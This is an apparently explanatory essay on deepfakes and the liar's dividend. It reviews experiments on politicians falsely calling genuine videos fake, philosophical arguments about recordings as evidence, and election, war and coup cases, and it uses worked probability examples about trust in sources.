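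Three of the four tests with video found no significant gain in support. In the fourth, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, oppositional rallying raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling was strong or that more people had heard of deepfakes by then, but they cannot tell which explanation is right. The comparison between formats is also imperfect, because politicians facing a transcript only had to call the story false and misleading, while those facing a video had to make the bolder claim that somebody had fabricated it.

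The gains against text may also have little to do with AI. In another of the experiments, 2,996 people saw only transcripts. Politicians who claimed the story was misinformation got 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologized, but only 0.06 more than those who simply denied it, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians could deny written reports long before deepfakes existed, and Chesney and Citron feared that deepfakes would let them deny recordings too. On that point the results from 2021 and 2022 are mostly reassuring.

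### Can a politician disown a video?

A more recent experiment seems to contradict them. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. That difference is close to one standard deviation and several times larger than any effect Schiff and colleagues found.

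Different comparison groups explain much of the conflict. Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising, which confirms that the politician did something wrong. Suppose a politician would score 3.9 after staying silent, 3.0 after apologising and 4.2 after lying. Of the 1.2-point gap between lying and apologising, only 0.3 points would be a benefit of lying, and the other 0.9 would be damage from confessing. These numbers are invented, but Grohmann and colleagues' experiment cannot rule them out because it had no silent group.

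The analysis of *why* the lie worked points the same way. Participants also rated how far they thought the video was technically manipulated, from 1 to 7, and the deepfake claim raised this rating by 0.94 points. Each extra point went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. The part of the effect that ran through belief in the fakery was therefore about 0.20 points, or

0.20 / 1.22 ≈ 16%,

roughly a sixth of the total. The other five-sixths must have some other source. The apology may have done the damage, or people may have seen defiance as a sign of leadership, since the rating scale included items such as "decisive" and "capable of strong leadership". Even the sixth is uncertain, because the researchers did not assign belief at random, the same weakness as in Vaccari and Chadwick's calculation. People who already thought well of a politician may have been more willing to believe the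 excuse.

Other differences could have made the lie more effective in the German experiment. Slurred speech is easier to blame on tampering than a clearly spoken remark, and slowing down a recording can produce it without AI. The German participants did not know the politicians, and by early 2024 they had probably heard more about deepfakes than Americans had in 2021. Grohmann and colleagues add that participants in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar with half the videos, which may have made those videos harder to disown.

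The 0.94-point increase in suspicion still matters, because it shows that a politician's word can affect whether people accept a genuine video. But it, too, is measured against an apology, which implies that the recording is real. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) provides the missing comparison with people who read nothing about the video. The researchers showed 788 Dutch people a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, a senior European Union politician, promoting the EU's climate policy. Some then read a fabricated fact-check that called the video a deepfake, some read one that said it contained inaccurate claims, and the rest read no fact-check.

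People who read either fact-check found the video less credible than people who read neither, and the difference remained three days later. In a pilot with 108 people, the deepfake accusation had lowered the video's credibility from 4.37 to 3.78 on a seven-point scale. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder accusation of inaccuracy, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much. Support for the climate policy did not change. The deepfake accusation came from what looked like a neutral fact-checker, which people may trust more than an accused politician, so a politician's own denial could have a smaller effect.

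These experiments suggest that falsely calling a real video a deepfake can weaken belief in the video more easily than it can repair the reputation of the person shown. Similarly, a fact-check lowered belief in the deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma but did not restore their reputations.

Falsely claiming that a recording is fake may also help someone without persuading anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on international criminal courts, gives the example of a commander who says that a recording of him giving an unlawful order is a voice clone. Even if the judges reject the claim, it can delay the trial and force the prosecution to pay for expert analysis. Surveys of belief and support would miss these benefits.

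### Trust in the media

None of this seems to have much effect on trust in the media as a whole. Schiff and colleagues found that trust was not significantly lower after a politician falsely claimed misinformation than after the politician stayed silent, for either text or video. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the false claim than after an apology, but it was also 0.09 lower after a plain denial than after an apology. The most likely explanation is that an apology raises trust, because the politician admits that the reporters were right. Trust may also have had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups said they trusted the media.

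Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on media trust either, though their sample was too small to detect a modest one. People who thought the video was manipulated did trust the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20). This may be because suspicion of a video erodes trust, or equally because people who distrust the media are quicker to call a video fake.

All of these experiments tested a single exposure. They provide no evidence about people who hear politicians dismiss genuine recordings every week for years, which is closer to what Chesney and Citron had in mind.

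### Scepticism or cynicism?

Lower trust is not always harmful. Vaccari and Chadwick raise the possibility that the doubt they measured was healthy scepticism rather than cynicism. A sceptic withholds belief until there is evidence and then follows it, while a cynic assumes that everything is false or manipulated and does not change their mind when the evidence arrives.

Suppose a genuine clip of Ruth Calder, the mayor in the earlier example, appears online without a source. Daniel says he doesn't know whether it is real. So does his neighbour, who thinks all political videos are faked. Both say they do not trust news on social media at all. The council then publishes the full recording of the meeting, and Daniel accepts the clip, while his neighbour calls the recording fake too. Researchers could not have distinguished the two by counting "don't know" answers or asking about trust, because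 their first answers were identical.

Testing people on both real and fake clips comes closer to distinguishing healthy scepticism from cynicism. If a warning produces healthy scepticism, it should increase doubt about fakes more than doubt about genuine videos. Of the experiments on doubt described here, only the first one by Ternovski and colleagues allows that comparison, and it found no such pattern, so the warning failed to produce useful scepticism. The experiment can't show whether participants became cynical, because it didn't give them further evidence and check whether they changed their minds.

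Schiff and colleagues' second experiment comes close to such a test. When some participants read a fact-check rejecting the politician's false claim of misinformation, the politician's gain in support disappeared. That looks more like scepticism than cynicism, although the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely statistically significant. Hameleers and Marquart's participants are harder to classify. The false fact-check initially did the most damage among people who considered climate change urgent and so were inclined to agree with the video. It may have misled them because they were careful and followed what looked like good evidence.

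Disbelief can also be partisan. Americans in the study by Barari and colleagues rejected genuine clips that did not suit their side. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a case from Sudan in which such disbelief was correct. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared a recording in which the country's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly discussed ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. Among the 106 most-liked comments, 37% expressed distrust of the source, and people objected mostly because the post clashed with their political views. Some commenters accepted the recording and rejected only the story that came with it. Those who rejected the recording had not necessarily noticed anything fake about it.

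## Do deepfakes threaten a society's ability to know what is true?

Deepfakes weaken recordings as evidence, which makes it harder for a society to settle what happened. Known cases from elections and wars fall well short of the larger failure some writers predict, in which people can no longer tell true from false or have stopped trying. One reason is that people judge a video by its source as well as its appearance, though this protects them only while they have sources they trust.

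### The infocalypse

The technologist Aviv Ovadya gave the larger prediction its name, "Infocalypse". *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018), a BuzzFeed News profile, describes a talk of that name that he gave to Bay Area technologists a few weeks before the 2016 US election. The talk was about social media rather than forged video. Ovadya argued that Facebook, Twitter and Google rewarded misleading material by putting clicks, shares and advertising money ahead of accuracy.

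By the time of *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya (2018) had become more worried about forgery. He warned of faked footage of a world leader ordering a nuclear strike and of a spouse's cloned voice asking for a bank password. He defined the infocalypse, which he spelled "infopocalypse", as "a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas". He also asked whether it would be worse for everyone to believe lies or for nobody to believe anything.

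Believing nothing is close to what Warzel's profile calls "reality apathy". Metro US's *The man who predicted the fake news crisis* describes this as people giving up when they discover that they cannot tell real from fake. Such apathy goes further than uncertainty about a particular claim. A 2019 essay for the Alliance for Securing Democracy adds "reality sharding", in which people choose what to believe and form increasingly like-minded groups.

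As an argument, the prediction rests on four premises:

1. Convincing forgery becomes cheap.
2. People cannot detect it.
3. They respond by believing false things or by giving up.
4. Institutions such as the press, the courts and the platforms cannot compensate.

Ovadya thought institutions could avoid failure. He proposed monitoring what spreads online, reviewing AI research for its effects on society, building technology to prove when and where a video was shot, and changing what platforms reward. He doubted that labelling forgeries would be enough, and Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with warnings have since supported that doubt.

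Epistemic security is a less dramatic term for what is at stake. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin et al., 2020) defines it as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. A society can have more or less of it, so deepfakes could do real harm without causing an infocalypse.

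Deepfakes could also do harm quickly. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, imagines a lunch hour in which British banking apps fail, queues form at cash machines and deepfake reports spread online. Frightened customers can bring down a sound bank within hours, long before the effect of a fake would fade.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Losing faith in video could also weaken other kinds of evidence. People learn about most public events through testimony, or what others tell them. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings help keep testimony honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie, as in 1974, when a White House tape revealed that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's Watergate inquiry. More often, people are careful about what they say because they know a recording might exist.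 Rini calls this function of recordings an epistemic backstop and considers the deterrence more important than the exposure.

She expects deepfakes to undermine it through a series of "backstop crises". In each, a damaging recording appears, the person recorded calls it a deepfake, and experts argue in public without settling the matter. It makes little difference who wins, because after enough of these disputes people would treat a recording as just another person's word. Liars would have less to fear from being recorded, and everyone would have less reason to trust what strangers tell them. The liar's dividend benefits one person in one dispute, but this erosion might take years, too long for a single-exposure experiment to detect.

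Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, replies that recordings deter fewer lies than Rini supposes. He imagines a man in a bar who leaves an acquaintance a voicemail saying that he is hard at work in the office. The man lies even though the message is itself a recording, because the acquaintance is unlikely to check. Recordings matter when somebody, such as the police, a journalist or a suspicious partner, might use them against the speaker. This narrows Rini's claim considerably, but the claim still applies to disputes about what powerful people said or did, which are the ones a society most needs to settle.

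Sorell also doubts that the Nixon tape would have the same effect today. In 1974 a few news organisations largely agreed on the facts, and most of the public followed and trusted them. When the US Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021, people around the world watched it live on television, yet millions of Americans still denied it or explained it away. Sorell concludes that deepfakes are unlikely to make such an environment much worse. He also notes that prosecutors used recordings of the attack to corroborate criminal charges. Video could therefore still settle questions in court even after many partisans had dismissed it, and a society could lose the ability to use it that way.

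### How much a video tells a viewer

Fallis (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry, because footage of an event could now appear even if the event never happened. The argument uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory of information, under which a video carries information about an event if seeing the video makes the event more probable.

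Suppose that Daniel, the resident in the earlier examples, hears a rumour that Ruth Calder, his mayor, insulted flood victims at a meeting. Before seeing any footage, he puts the probability at 0.2. If she did say it, there is a 50% chance that footage will appear. If she did not, there is a 1% chance that somebody will release a convincing fake. In 1,000 such situations, she would have made the remark in 200, and footage would appear in 100 of those. Fakes would appear in 8 of the other 800. So if Daniel sees footage, the probability that she said it is

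100 / (100 + 8) ≈ 0.93.

Now suppose forgery becomes easier, and fakes appear in 10% of the cases where she said nothing of the kind. There are 80 fakes instead of 8, and the probability is

100 / (100 + 80) ≈ 0.56.

The footage used to nearly settle the question, and now it leaves the odds almost even. It still carries some information, because it raises Daniel's probability that the mayor is guilty from 0.2 to 0.56. It would be worthless only if it were as likely to appear when she was innocent as when she was guilty.

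Daniel could make two mistakes here. If better forgery has made fakes common but he still assumes they are rare, he will be 93% sure when he should be 56% sure, and forgers will often deceive him. If fakes are still rare but alarming news coverage has convinced him that they are common, he will doubt footage that deserves his confidence, even if nobody has made any new fakes.

The prevalence of fakes is harder to estimate than the example suggests. Sorell points out that many deepfakes deceive nobody, such as a labelled reconstruction of Franklin Roosevelt's wartime meetings. Others never reach a given viewer or concern people the viewer has no interest in. The 10% in the example is therefore the chance that a deceptive fake of this mayor reaches Daniel, and the total amount of AI video online is a poor guide to it. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, similarly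 accepts that deepfakes may produce more false alarms but argues that the threat to knowledge might still be negligible. That seems right for most everyday footage, which nobody has a motive to forge, but it is less reassuring for footage of a candidate in the last week of a campaign.

### What a trusted source adds

So far Daniel has judged the footage without knowing where it came from. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that people have never relied on recordings in that way. He compares video to an instrument such as a thermometer, which is reliable only because people design, use and maintain it properly. Trust in video likewise depends on shared rules for filming, editing and publishing it, and on penalties for breaking them. Deceptive deepfakes break those rules, as misleading edits and false captions already did. On this view, deepfakes make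 video somewhat less reliable but do not change what kind of evidence it is.

A source that checks footage can help even when fakes are common. Suppose a local broadcaster checks clips before showing them, and airs 80 of the 100 genuine clips and, by mistake, 4 of the 80 fakes. If Daniel sees the clip there, the probability that the mayor made the remark is 80/84, or 0.95, which is slightly higher than when fakes were rare and nobody checked.

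The benefit disappears if viewers do not trust the broadcaster:

| What the viewer thinks of the broadcaster | Broadcasts if she said it | Broadcasts if she did not | Probability she said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It checks footage well | 80 | 4 | 0.95 |
| It cannot tell fakes from genuine clips | 80 | 64 | 0.56 |
| It would show such a clip whether or not it was true | 80 | 320 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the viewer learns nothing from the broadcast, even if the footage is genuine and was carefully checked. Two neighbours could therefore watch the same clip and, given their different assumptions, reasonably end up with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20. This resembles reality sharding more than apathy, and the neighbours disagree because of their views of the broadcaster rather than the quality of the fakes.

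Viewers who trust no single source can still compare several. If two people independently filmed the meeting, and each clip on its own would raise the probability to 0.56, the two together raise it to 0.86. But this works only if the clips are independent, and Rini warns that somebody who can generate one fake can quickly generate a second to corroborate it.

She could also reply that relying on a broadcaster concedes her main point. If Daniel believes the clip only because he trusts whoever showed it, the clip has become a form of testimony and can't serve as an independent check on testimony. Habgood-Coote answers that sources can check one another without any of them being the final authority. This works in a town with several competing newsrooms, but less well where one organisation controls the news or where the footage would expose the people who are supposed to verify it.

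Habgood-Coote supports his view with history. William Mumler passed off multiple exposures as photographs of ghosts. In 1869, after his trial, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert used actors to stage atrocities by the Paris Commune and pasted photographs of the rebels' heads onto the actors' bodies. American newspapers commonly altered pictures in the following decades. Then journalists came to see accuracy as part of their profession, and "fake", once a neutral word for a technique, became an insult.

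This history shows that trust in images can recover without a technical solution, though recovery can take decades. One New York paper was still printing staged composites of the news in 1927. At that time, editors decided which pictures most people saw, whereas now anyone can publish to a large audience. Habgood-Coote also argued that good deepfakes were hard to make and needed large sets of images, but current tools can animate a single photograph.

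### Deepfakes in elections

The premise that forgery is cheap now looks sound, but cheap forgery may change less than it seems to. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case of AI use that a *Wired* project had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive material would have been cheap to make without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that it is more useful to study people's demand for misinformation than its supply.

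The review covers only uses that somebody noticed, and successful forgeries are the most likely to go unnoticed. It also counts items, not how many people saw them. Even so, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that forgery was about to overwhelm elections in 2024.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers one reason so much political AI content is not deceptive. Influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because attacks that hid their use of AI carried legal and reputational risks. Anonymous accounts have less to lose, so some probably do not show this restraint.

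Most US state laws on political deepfakes only require political actors to disclose their use of AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, warns in the article that legislators will be "addressing yesterday's problems".

Disclosing that a video is fake would not remove all the harm. Rini describes a January 2018 Reddit request for a fake sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya. The user wrote, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done." Apparently nobody made the video, but the later experiment with Pelosi and Buma supports the user's reasoning. Such a video could badly hurt its target without making the public less able to tell what is true.

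### War, a coup and a denied recording

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, forgers released deepfake videos of both presidents, Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin, in an early wartime use of the technology. Habgood-Coote found neither remotely believable. Zelensky's head sat off-centre on his neck and was a different colour, while Putin's teeth popped in and out of view. The failures show that a war does not make people accept any fake they see, but we can infer little from them about what today's far better tools could do.

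A genuine video may have caused more trouble in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018 and was not seen in public for months. When he appeared in a video late that year, some opponents called it a deepfake, and some believed that he had died and that the military was using his image to stay in power. Bongo later reappeared, and Rini thinks the video was unlikely to be fake, but she reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt. The possibility of a deepfake let people doubt the video without anyone making a convincing forgery, but the president's long absence had also given them a reason for suspicion, so the idea of deepfakes was probably not the only cause.

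Denial does not always work. Also in 2018, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment and released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, since he heard his own voice only through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon had to resign. The reporter could say when, where and how she had made the recording, which gave people more evidence than the sound of a voice.

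### Why falling trust proves little about deepfakes

Growing distrust of the news is not enough to show that the infocalypse has begun. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) lists realistic fake content alongside rising distrust of governments and traditional news media, but both can grow at the same time without one causing the other.

Some of the distrust came too early for deepfakes to explain much of it. Sorell cites a June 2022 news report that more people were avoiding the news and trusting it less, when he still regarded deepfake technology as a specialist tool. He also notes that in early 2022 most Republicans reportedly still believed fraud had compromised the 2020 election, a belief that did not depend on deepfakes. Seger and colleagues point to other pressures on reliable information, including competition for attention and close-knit groups that reject whatever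 challenges their views. Any of these pressures could lower trust while deepfakes were spreading.

Surveying people about how many deepfakes they have seen would not show whether deepfakes reduce trust in the news. People would leave out the deepfakes that fooled them, and those who already distrust the media may count genuine clips as fakes. The people who report seeing the most deepfakes could therefore be the ones who trust the news least, even if deepfakes had no effect on trust.

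Steady trust would not prove that deepfakes are harmless either. Some people might respond to fakes by relying more on established news organisations while others give up on the news, and these changes could cancel out in the average.

If fakes of the mayor really have become ten times as common, Daniel is right to lower his confidence that an unsourced clip is real from 93% to 56%. But a survey would record his greater caution as declining trust in online video.
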